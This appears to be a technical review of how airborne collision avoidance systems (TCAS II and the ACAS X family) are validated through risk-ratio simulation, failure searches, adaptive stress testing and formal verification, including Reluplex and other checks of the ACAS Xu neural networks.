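Turns work well by themselves, but adding them to vertical advisories removes only about a fifth of the remaining NMACs. A drone that climbs poorly would probably benefit more from adding turns. Speed changes do much less, because slowing down cannot prevent a head-on collision. Speed changes alone do not meet the risk ratio limits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the study gives as 0.18 against intruders without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against those with one.

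The low ratios in the table assume that the pilot always responds. The study also considered a pilot who ignores all advisories in 10% of encounters and sometimes follows only the turn or only the vertical advisory. With this pilot, the NMAC probability rises to 3.31 × 10⁻⁴, a risk ratio of 11%. More than 90% of that risk comes from encounters where the pilot ignores every advisory, so further improvements to the logic would hardly reduce it.

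Other researchers have used these figures without modeling the pilot. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxi traffic, adjusts its collision estimates with an ACAS X risk ratio of 0.005, the result for a pilot who always follows both vertical and speed advisories. With a less reliable pilot, the risk ratio could be more than twenty times higher.

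### Europe, rotorcraft and small drones

The largest public assessment of ACAS X outside the United States is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It compares a revised version of Xa with TCAS 7.1 on encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or some 400 years of flying by the world's jet transports at today's rate. The simulator runs only the encounters and skips the uneventful hours between them.

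The encounters came from a new European model, which used the American method and more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Where the recordings showed that TCAS had issued an advisory, the modelers removed its effect on the flight path. The American team could not do this in 2008.

Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, depending on whether the intruder broadcast its position. It was about 47% safer when one pilot did not respond, and it issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories overall. The reduction in alerts is close to the American result from 2013, but the safety gains are smaller. The two studies used different software, traffic and assumptions about pilots, and no single difference clearly explains the smaller gains.

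TCAS was still more effective than Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, although the difference was about a tenth of Xa's overall benefit. Xa issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters in which Xa issued no advisory involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting Xa, monitoring it in service, and teaching pilots that some very close encounters will produce no advisory.

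The public results for ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, are preliminary. Adami, Calhoun and colleagues (2021), in *NASA-CAL Analytics ACAS Xr v1 Integration*, combined planned air taxi and cargo flights with 21 days of traffic recorded in Southern California. They simulated each of the roughly 10 million resulting encounters with and without Xr. For four of the days, their slides list what appear to be NMAC counts for air taxis. The total falls from 793 without Xr to 58 with it. Of the 58, 52 occurred on one day, and the slides do not explain why. On the other three days, Xr reduced the count by about 99%.

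ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, also has to avoid terrain and obstacles, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. A risk ratio for encounters between two aircraft therefore measures only part of what the system has to do.

### Which results are public

The minutes of the 2020 meeting are public. They describe the Xu tests and their main conclusions but reproduce few of the numbers from the charts. The standard, DO-386, is sold with some supplementary documents. Only members of the joint committee have access to the supporting analyses, including the final safety assessment of ACAS Xu. An outsider can therefore learn that Xu performed better than DAIDALUS in the severe categories, but cannot check the margin or its uncertainty from the minutes.

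In an independent test, *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared Xu with the paper's own method. The test used eight combinations of heading and speed in which two aircraft at the same altitude would collide if neither turned. When both aircraft carried Xu and responded after one second, one of the eight encounters led to a loss of well clear. With a delay of four seconds, none did. With a delay of 12 seconds, two encounters led to a loss of well clear and one to an NMAC. The paper's method avoided both outcomes in all eight encounters, but it used information about planned routes that Xu does not use. Eight hand-built encounters cannot be used to estimate risk in real traffic, but they show that Xu can fail when the response is slow, even if both aircraft carry it and the sensors are perfect.

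## Searching for failures instead of counting them

A risk ratio is an estimate of how often a collision avoidance system fails. Engineers also need to know how the system fails before they can correct a fault or decide that it is tolerable. They need encounters in realistic proportions to estimate the ratio, but can concentrate on difficult encounters when searching for failures. In one large search of this kind, researchers missed a fault in TCAS II because they examined only part of what they had simulated.

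### The late-reversal fault

Version 7 of TCAS II, completed in 2000, was the first that could reverse an advisory when both aircraft carried TCAS. Suppose TCAS advises one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descends because a controller told them to. Both aircraft are now descending. TCAS should reverse both advisories so that the second crew, which is following TCAS, climbs instead.

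Version 7 could make this reversal too late or not at all. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, trace the problem partly to an assumption that each crew follows its own advisory. When a crew disobeyed a "climb" advisory, their TCAS unit calculated that climbing would still work if they obeyed, so it kept the advisory. If their aircraft had the lower transponder address, it also had priority, which could prevent the other unit from reversing. The software also required a minimum vertical separation before it would reverse, which two aircraft descending side by side might never reach.

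European analysts found the fault in simulations and described it in April 2000. Lincoln Laboratory had tested the same version and missed it. Chludzinski (1999), in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*, analyzed about two million deliberately difficult encounters and sorted the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs) into 17 groups. She judged every group either unlikely to occur or impossible to fix. But the detailed analysis covered only encounters in which both crews obeyed their advisories. For crews that ignored them, she only counted NMACs and found far fewer than with the previous version. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, wrote that the earlier analysis could not have identified the fault, and that its scope was narrow because time and funding were limited.

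On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided over Japan, and people were injured. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory. TCAS did not reverse its first advisory in either case, a fault that Espindle and colleagues describe as a likely factor in both. A reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the accidents.

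RTCA had dissolved its TCAS committee in the summer of 2001, between the two events. American laboratories began examining the European correction in April 2004, once the committee was meeting again, and the specification for the corrected version 7.1 appeared in June 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the FAA's representative on an international working group still thought that December that it was premature to consider a worldwide installation deadline. He cited the different levels of risk in Europe and the United States and open questions about the time and hardware an upgrade would need.

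By 2006, analysts knew of 12 incidents involving the fault, eight of them in Europe. Zeitlin and colleagues estimate a frequency of 4.7 events per million flight hours, based on only two events at one large airline in 14 months. They expect about one event in 220 to end in a collision, which would mean one collision in Europe every four years. The 95% confidence interval for the frequency corresponds to a range from one collision a year to one every 30 years.

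Even a fault this serious can be hard to see in a risk ratio. In the American simulations of 2009, version 7.1 lowered the ratio against a crew that ignores TCAS only from 9.85% to 9.61%. But in encounters built around the fault, Zeitlin and colleagues report that the correction reduced NMACs by 46%. The corrected software monitors its own aircraft's vertical rate and stops assuming compliance if the crew is not following the advisory. It can also reverse an advisory with less vertical separation. Near the ground, the reduction was only 24%, because advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach and leave little time to detect that a crew is not complying.

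The accidents are a good reason to take simulated failures seriously, but fixing every one can do harm. The European simulations had also revealed a related failure, in which an aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude and starts to return. TCAS tells both aircraft to cross each other's altitude, both crews obey, and a late reversal sends them back toward each other. The first correction included a remedy for this, but Lincoln Laboratory found that the remedy caused new NMACs when both crews obeyed. The designers withdrew it to avoid delaying the rest of the correction, partly because nobody had seen this failure in real traffic. The new NMACs were a better reason to withdraw it than the lack of real cases, which was a weak reason because the main fault had also appeared in simulations before anyone saw it in flight.

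### Sweeps over extreme values

Lincoln Laboratory's difficult encounters came from a program at the FAA's technical center. The program simulates every combination of selected values for a few quantities, such as vertical rate and acceleration. It times the maneuvers to be as hard as possible for TCAS to handle, so some encounters are bound to end in an NMAC.

The encounters fall into 20 classes, depending on how each aircraft maneuvers and whether their planned paths cross in altitude. An appendix to Chludzinski's 2009 report lists the values. The table below shows them for two related classes, in which one aircraft keeps a steady vertical rate and the other accelerates upward.

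| Quantity | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Planned vertical separation at closest approach | −750 to 750 ft, in steps of 250 | 7 |
| Vertical rate of the steady aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min, in steps of 2,000 | 6 |
| Vertical rate of the other aircraft | 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 ft/min | 3 |
| Its vertical acceleration | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35 g | 4 |
| Time of the acceleration | 20, 25 or 30 seconds before closest approach | 3 |
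| Small altitude offset | −20 or 20 ft | 2 |
| Altitude | 3,700 or 7,500 ft | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 6,048 encounters. All the classes together have 45,768 encounters. Running these with different TCAS versions, altitude reporting and crew responses produced about 8.4 million simulations for version 7.1.

Chludzinski looked for encounters whose outcome differed between TCAS versions 7 and 7.1. She grouped them by features such as the vertical rates and the sequence of advisories, then studied one example from each group second by second. When one crew ignored its advisory, version 7.1 prevented 648 NMACs that had occurred with version 7 and added 40. In encounters with aircraft without TCAS, it prevented 223 and added 18. When both crews obeyed, it prevented none and added 23.

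Most of those 23 have the same cause. An aircraft climbing at 5,000 feet per minute receives an advisory to descend. The crew obeys, but the aircraft needs time to stop climbing, so for several seconds it moves in the same vertical direction as the intruder. The corrected software wrongly treats this as the situation it was corrected to handle and reverses the advisories unnecessarily. In 21 of the 23 cases the aircraft also reported altitude in steps of 100 feet, which is rare for aircraft with TCAS. The improvement elsewhere therefore outweighed the new failures. Their cause would have remained unknown without the second-by-second study.

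These numbers are a poor estimate of how often either version fails in real traffic, because the grid contains far too many unusual encounters. According to class weights from a 1993 MITRE study, both aircraft fly almost level in about 40% of encounters, but such encounters account for only 84 of the 45,768 combinations (0.2%). Two of the classes in which both aircraft maneuver have about 0.2% of the weight but 20% of the combinations.

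A sweep also becomes impractical when aircraft maneuver repeatedly. If an aircraft had three choices each second for 40 seconds, there would be about 12 billion billion possible flight paths. The FAA's program therefore allows each aircraft at most one planned vertical maneuver and measures only vertical separation, so it cannot find a failure that depends on a turn.

### A genetic search for encounters that defeat ACAS Xu

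A genetic algorithm can search for dangerous encounters without trying every combination. It starts with random encounters, keeps the most dangerous ones and combines their features. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, applied this method to ACAS Xu. Its source code was not public, so they wrote their own version based on two Lincoln Laboratory reports from 2010 and 2011. They tried to follow the reports closely but could not guarantee that their version performed like the original.

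Nine numbers describe each encounter. Two are the ownship's ground speed and vertical speed, and three are the intruder's ground speed, direction and vertical speed. The other four are the time until closest approach and the horizontal distance, angle and vertical distance that give the intruder's position at that moment. The program works backward from closest approach to find where the intruder starts. The ownship's starting position and direction can be the same every time, because only the relative positions affect the system.

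Both aircraft hold their initial velocities except for random disturbances and avoidance maneuvers. The program simulates each encounter 100 times, because the disturbances can change the outcome, and calculates a fitness score:

fitness = (1/100) Σ 10,000 / (1 + dₖ)

Here dₖ is the smallest distance between the aircraft in run k, or zero if they collide. A collision contributes 10,000 to the sum, while a miss by 99 units contributes only 100. The score therefore depends mostly on the number of collisions, but near misses still guide the search when there are no collisions yet.

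The program began with 200 random encounters. Encounters with higher scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each new encounter combined its parents' nine numbers, with some random changes. Five generations, or 1,000 encounters and 100,000 simulations, took about five minutes on a laptop. Most scores in the first generation were low, and high scores became more common with each generation.

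Most of the highest-scoring encounters were tail approaches, in which one aircraft descends while the other climbs toward it from behind. In these, 80 to 90 of every 100 runs ended in a collision, compared with fewer than five in a head-on encounter. Zou and colleagues suggest that the low closing speed makes the risk seem small until the aircraft are already very close, when a slight disturbance can cause a collision.

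The researchers did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with EUROCONTROL's tests, which included encounters where the aircraft closed slowly and ACAS Xa issued no advisory. The search tested a reconstruction of an early Xu design, so whether the standardized version fails in the same way is unknown. For a developer, the most useful result is a specific kind of encounter to test on the real software.

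### Adaptive stress testing

The genetic search looks for dangerous encounters, however improbable. This can waste effort, because almost any system will fail if an intruder swerves into it at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. The paper tests prototypes of ACAS Xa, not Xu.

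The method treats the search as a game against the collision avoidance system. Each second, the search program chooses how the aircraft maneuver, and the 2008 American encounter model gives the probability of that choice. Pilots follow the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. During the delay, they fly as the search program directs. While following an advisory, they still turn and change speed as the program directs, because ACAS Xa controls only their vertical motion.

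Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, guides the choices. The reward at each step is:

- a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in an NMAC;
- −d, if it ends without one, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft;
- log p before the end, where p is the probability density of the latest maneuver.

The penalty −d steers the search toward closer approaches before it has found an NMAC. The logarithms favor likely sequences of maneuvers, because adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. For example, suppose one route to an NMAC needs three maneuvers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another needs three with a probability of 0.2 each. The products are 0.0025 and 0.008, so the second route scores higher.

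The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers could not read or reset its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random-number generator. The search program selects a seed, a number that determines which random values the generator produces next. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the program can return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds from the beginning.

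It organizes the sequences it has tried into a tree, in which each branch is a seed. In every simulation it follows the tree by choosing the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward after taking that branch, N the number of visits to the current point and n the number of times the program has tried the branch. The constant c determines how strongly the search favors branches it has rarely tried. When the program leaves the known tree, it adds a new point, completes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also limits how many seeds it tries at each point. After 100 visits there are about 25, so it can try each of them several times instead of always starting something new.

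The search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps for each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft. It found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of the situations. In a separate comparison that gave both methods equal computing time, the search found more NMACs as that time increased, while ordinary random sampling found none.

### How the ACAS X prototypes failed

In several of the NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was reacting. ACAS X issues a climb advisory because the aircraft is above the intruder, but by the time the pilot responds five seconds later, the aircraft is below the intruder and the climb takes it back toward the intruder. In one such encounter, ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot again needed time to respond, and an NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

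Fast turns caused other failures by suddenly shortening the time until the aircraft met. Some pilots maneuvered strongly against an advisory during the delay before obeying it. In other encounters, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one abruptly climbed or descended toward the other. Most NMACs had several of these causes, and Lee and colleagues judge the combinations very unlikely in practice.

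ACAS X could prevent some of the sudden-maneuver failures by alerting earlier, but it would then alert more often in ordinary traffic. The team considered these failures rare enough to accept the risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

The search also found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting situations with three aircraft, all flying toward the same point. One kind of NMAC resulted from the way aircraft coordinate in pairs. An aircraft between two others can receive "do not climb" from one and "do not descend" from the other. Normally it stays level while the others go around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, and ACAS X instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation.

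The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. It is the only failure for which Lee and colleagues mention a planned correction. Its importance depends on how often three aircraft meet. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in radar data that encounters with more than two aircraft, though rarer than those with two, are more common than they had expected.

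### Failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoids

When a new system replaces an old one, the most worrying failures are those that the old system would have prevented. To find them, the team ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS 7.1. Both used the same random seeds, so the aircraft behaved identically until the systems gave different advice. The search earned the highest reward when the aircraft had an NMAC under ACAS X but stayed far apart under TCAS.

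In one encounter the search found, two aircraft start out flying apart but turning toward each other. At 25 seconds they tighten their turns, and the time left before they meet falls rapidly. At 31 seconds, ACAS X issues advisories for them to cross each other's altitude. The pilots need five seconds to react, so neither aircraft responds until 36 seconds, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs four seconds later.

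With the standard acceleration of 0.25 g, an aircraft that starts level can change its altitude by only about 64 feet in four seconds. Two aircraft moving in opposite directions can change their relative altitude by about 130 feet, but they use part of that to reach the same altitude. TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting earlier. Lee and colleagues doubt, however, that aircraft would normally get into the starting position.

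In another encounter, ACAS X caused an NMAC that would not have happened without an advisory. The aircraft were moving toward each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, they passed safely. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but during the five-second delay they moved at least 700 feet closer vertically, and they crossed before they could level off. ACAS X then issued stronger advisories in the original direction, which brought them back together.

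The team searched from 2,700 starting situations, with 3,000 simulations for each, and kept the ten best results from every search. Of these 27,000 results, 28 were NMACs, from ten starting situations. When the researchers reversed the search to find cases in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39 NMACs from 22 starting situations. Several of these involved badly timed reversals, even though version 7.1 includes the correction for the late-reversal fault. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude and crossed in altitude three times because each response came too late.

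Lee and colleagues find the difference between 28 and 39 reassuring because it agrees with the ordinary simulations. The numbers of starting situations are a better comparison, since one situation can produce up to ten variants of the same NMAC. This comparison favors ACAS X more strongly. Neither comparison gives the relative risk, because the counts depend on how easily the search finds failures as well as on how common they are.

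### Likelihoods without rates

The search gives a probability density for each failure it finds. The density is 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the encounter with tightening turns and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the one in which ACAS X instructed both aircraft to level off. It is much higher, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, for an encounter in which one aircraft flies almost straight and level while the other turns and climbs at more than 80 feet per second. Researchers can use these densities to decide which failures to examine first, but they are not probabilities per encounter or per flight hour.

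The failure rate is the total probability of all sequences of maneuvers that end in an NMAC, so even an exact probability for one sequence would not give it. The most probable sequence may contribute very little to the total. For example, if that sequence had a probability of one in a billion, a million others with a probability of one in a trillion each would together be a thousand times as likely. To estimate the total, engineers have to return to random sampling, usually with importance sampling.

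A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The search found no NMAC in 82 starting situations with two aircraft, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether an NMAC was impossible or the search had missed it. The tree search approaches the best answer as the number of simulations grows without limit, but it is not guaranteed to get close in 2,000 simulations. For this reason, Katz and colleagues' 2025 survey contrasts stress testing with mathematical proof, which can give guarantees under stated assumptions.

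A search is also limited to failures that its simulator can produce. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors were perfect and every pilot eventually obeyed. The search therefore could not test a crew that ignores its advisory throughout an encounter, which is the main element of the late-reversal fault. The researchers could have added such crews to the simulator, but only if they had anticipated that behavior.

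Other dangers lie outside the system's intended role. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. It issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet, and the aircraft were only about 300 feet above the ground. A search for collisions that included low altitudes could have shown how little protection TCAS provides there, which a search for errors in the logic would have missed. Katz and colleagues see the accident as evidence that rotorcraft need ACAS Xr.

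Once engineers understand a failure, they can build a set of similar encounters to test later systems. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA results from 2018 for a set of 100,000 encounters named after the late-reversal fault. NMACs occurred in 4.1% of these encounters with TCAS 7.1 and 1.9% with ACAS Xa, a reduction of 54%. In two broader sets of encounters, the reductions were only 17% and 20%.

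## What mathematical proof adds

Unlike a search, a mathematical proof can establish that a failure is impossible in a precisely described model. It covers every case the model allows, including infinitely many flight paths. The model has to be simple enough to reason about, so most proofs about ACAS X assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A proof can show that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is impossible from certain starting positions, but not how often aircraft get into other positions.

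### The safe region for an advisory

The most extensive proofs concern a prototype of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, and appear in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015). The researchers worked with the system's developers and had FAA funding. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which no NMAC can occur if the pilot follows that advisory. They could not prove that ACAS X always prevents an NMAC, because two aircraft may already be too close for any maneuver to help.

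Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The least a pilot can do to comply is accelerate upward at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate, then hold it. Let v be the ownship's initial vertical speed, u the advised speed, both relative to the intruder, and a the acceleration. After t seconds, the ownship has climbed

H(t) = vt + at²/2, while t is less than (u − v)/a

H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

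Now let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed and h the intruder's initial height above the ownship. In a head-on encounter, the intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t,

|r − ct| > 500 feet or H(t) − h > 100 feet

A pilot who climbs harder than this stays above the lowest permitted path, so checking that one path covers all the others.

For example, suppose two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude approach head-on at 400 knots. A pilot who responds at once needs 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,250 feet apart. The team also modeled a pilot who takes three seconds to respond and might accelerate up or down at a third of g in the meantime. If that pilot first pushes the nose down, the climb takes 17 seconds, and the required distance grows to about 12,000 feet. The proof has to cover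 this response, however unlikely it is.

The team wrote the encounter as a short program that repeats any number of times. In each round, the system keeps its advisory or picks another one that is safe, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The team used KeYmaera, software that checks proofs about such programs, to confirm that no run starting in the safe region ends in an NMAC. A geometric argument extends the result from head-on encounters to straight paths that cross at any angle.

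### Comparing the safe regions with the table

The theorem does not depend on the ACAS X table, so the team still had to compare the two. They derived an equivalent formula that a computer can evaluate without following the aircraft through time, then used it to check the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, meaning the table's choice was not provably safe but another advisory was. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory passed the test, so they were not all safe.

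*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer study, counts the two groups separately. It applied the same test to about 196 billion points at which no advisory was yet in force. The table's choice was provably safe at 85 to 87% of these points. Roughly 8% were counterexamples, and at another 5 to 7% no advisory was provably safe. As with the FAA's sweeps over extreme values, these percentages do not measure risk in real traffic.

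Many of the counterexamples were also harmless. In the first model, the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. Adding a follow-up advisory to the model in the 2016 study reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot changes anything, the ownship passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table advises "do not climb". If the ownship's pilot levels off immediately and receives no further advisory, the aircraft pass only 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of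 when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers then began improving. According to the 2016 study, which describes the same behavior, the ACAS X team had also found it through simulation.

The comparison did not prove that the prototype was safe in flight, even for straight paths. In flight, the software interpolates between grid points, and the best advisory in the middle of a grid cell can differ from the best one at every corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. The comparison also left out the penalties that the software adds in flight for terrain and coordination.

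Later work removed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may maneuver within set limits. They identified conditions under which the ownship always has some maneuver that prevents a collision. This gives the pilot a weaker guarantee than the earlier theorem, which covers every way of following a safe advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) used the earlier theorem to show how a proof can carry over when engineers rewrite the model.

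### The "ACAS Xu networks"

In machine-learning research, "ACAS Xu" usually means a set of 45 small neural networks that imitate the table for turn advisories from an early prototype. The 2020 standard uses the tables themselves, not these networks. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues describe compression with neural networks only as something that recent work has explored. Neither a proof about the networks nor a failure in them therefore shows whether the standardized system is safe.

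Researchers tried compressing the prototype's table because it took up more than 2 gigabytes, which might be too much for certified aircraft hardware. The networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes the table's other five variables as inputs, such as the intruder's distance and bearing, and scores five options: a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second ("weak"), a left or right turn at 3 degrees per second ("strong"), and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

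Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but they cannot test every input to a network, which accepts any values within its input ranges. The network might behave unexpectedly between the tested values, and even the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier evaluations could not rule this out.

### What Reluplex checked

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can check all inputs in a range at once. Each network contains 300 units that compute max(0, x), so each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we know which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

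Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs these violations one by one. It considers a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. If it rules out every case, the property holds for the whole range of inputs being checked.

One of the ten properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the drone. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second (569 knots) or more. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks it tested. This is a reasonable check on the network's consistency, but it does not show that the drone would avoid a collision, because at these speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes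 the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time.

The other results were mixed:

- A limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is slow and far away held in 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.
- In the same situation, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score, but it did in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.
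- A similar property to the one about an intruder directly ahead, for a slower intruder flying away from the drone, held in all 42 networks tested.
- Of six properties tested on one network each, four held, one ran out of time and one failed. The failure exposed an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers limited the rounding errors but said that this did not guarantee correct results.

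### Sensible decisions that end in a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. In flight, each turn changes the situation for the network's next decision, so safety depends on the whole sequence of decisions. Engineers call this closed-loop behavior.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions in closed loop. They made the conditions as favorable to the networks as they could, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

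The researchers worked backward from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the command needed to reach that group. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, the distance at which an encounter begins. To limit the number of cases, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it without rounding.

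The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a drone is flying at 68 knots and an intruder approaches from behind at 652 knots, at the same altitude. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. After seven seconds, the networks output a command to turn right, and they keep doing so for almost a minute. The drone turns by nearly 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

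These speeds are extreme, but another collision involved an intruder flying at only 231 knots. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder passed directly behind the drone and its measured angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network treats them as far apart.

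Bak and Tran did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. They did not test the original table, so some of the collisions they found may come from the prototype's logic and others from compressing the table into neural networks. The networks also lack the vertical advisories of the standardized system.

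### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The networks are still a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both used the ten properties from 2017, split into 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of the original runs took days or never finished. The competitions measure progress in verification software, and they still test single decisions.

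Other researchers calculate how likely a violation is when a property does not always hold. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for the property that 35 networks violated, which concerns slow, distant intruders. Its bounds on the probability are mostly tighter than those from an earlier method. However, it counts "clear of conflict" as unsafe when that is the network's best option, while the original 2017 property only requires that it not be the worst. For a slow intruder 9 nautical miles away, "clear of conflict" would normally be good advice. The result may still be useful for comparing software, but it is not evidence about collision risk.

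In a third study, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with tables that they describe as certified. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99% of points where the tables required no turn, but at only 57 to 70% of points where the tables required a turn. Some of these disagreements may be mild, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one. The networks may also have been trained on a different version of the tables, because these tables have ten values for the time until loss of vertical separation and the networks have only nine.

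The team then compressed the tables, without changing any of the advice, by converting them to binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3. The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores. ACAS Xu has to compare scores when there are several intruders, so the diagrams cannot yet handle that case.

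Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check the ten properties on the tables, and four of them failed on at least one table. They conclude that some properties verified on the networks do not hold for the logic that the networks approximate. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because two of the four failed only on tables whose networks the 2017 study had not tested for those properties. The other two concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the team must have checked a modified version. The property that had exposed a disagreement between a network and the table held for the table, which supports the 2017 finding.

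*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the network but uses the original table where the network is unreliable. Software divides the possible situations into boxes along the table's grid lines and checks whether the network's advice in each box is consistent with the table. Boniol and colleagues estimate that the extra table entries raise storage from 0.5 to at least 65 megabytes for each table. The approach guarantees that the combined system agrees with the table, so any fault in the table remains.

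### Combining proof and simulation

Bak and Tran compared their backward search with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft flew at the same altitude, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. The batches averaged 17 collisions each. The slowest intruder in any of these collisions flew at 550 knots, so none of the 150 million simulations produced a collision like the one the backward search found at 231 knots. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one simulation in 21 million ended in a collision.

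The proof leaves out sensor errors and later advisories, so simulation is still needed to find out whether such failures matter when these are included. The ACAS X team turned many of the counterexamples from the safe regions into simulated encounters, and the complete system resolved many of them with later advisories. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), from work at NASA's Ames Research Center, had already applied probabilistic verification, a method between proof and simulation that calculates the probability of failure in a model instead of estimating it from random draws.

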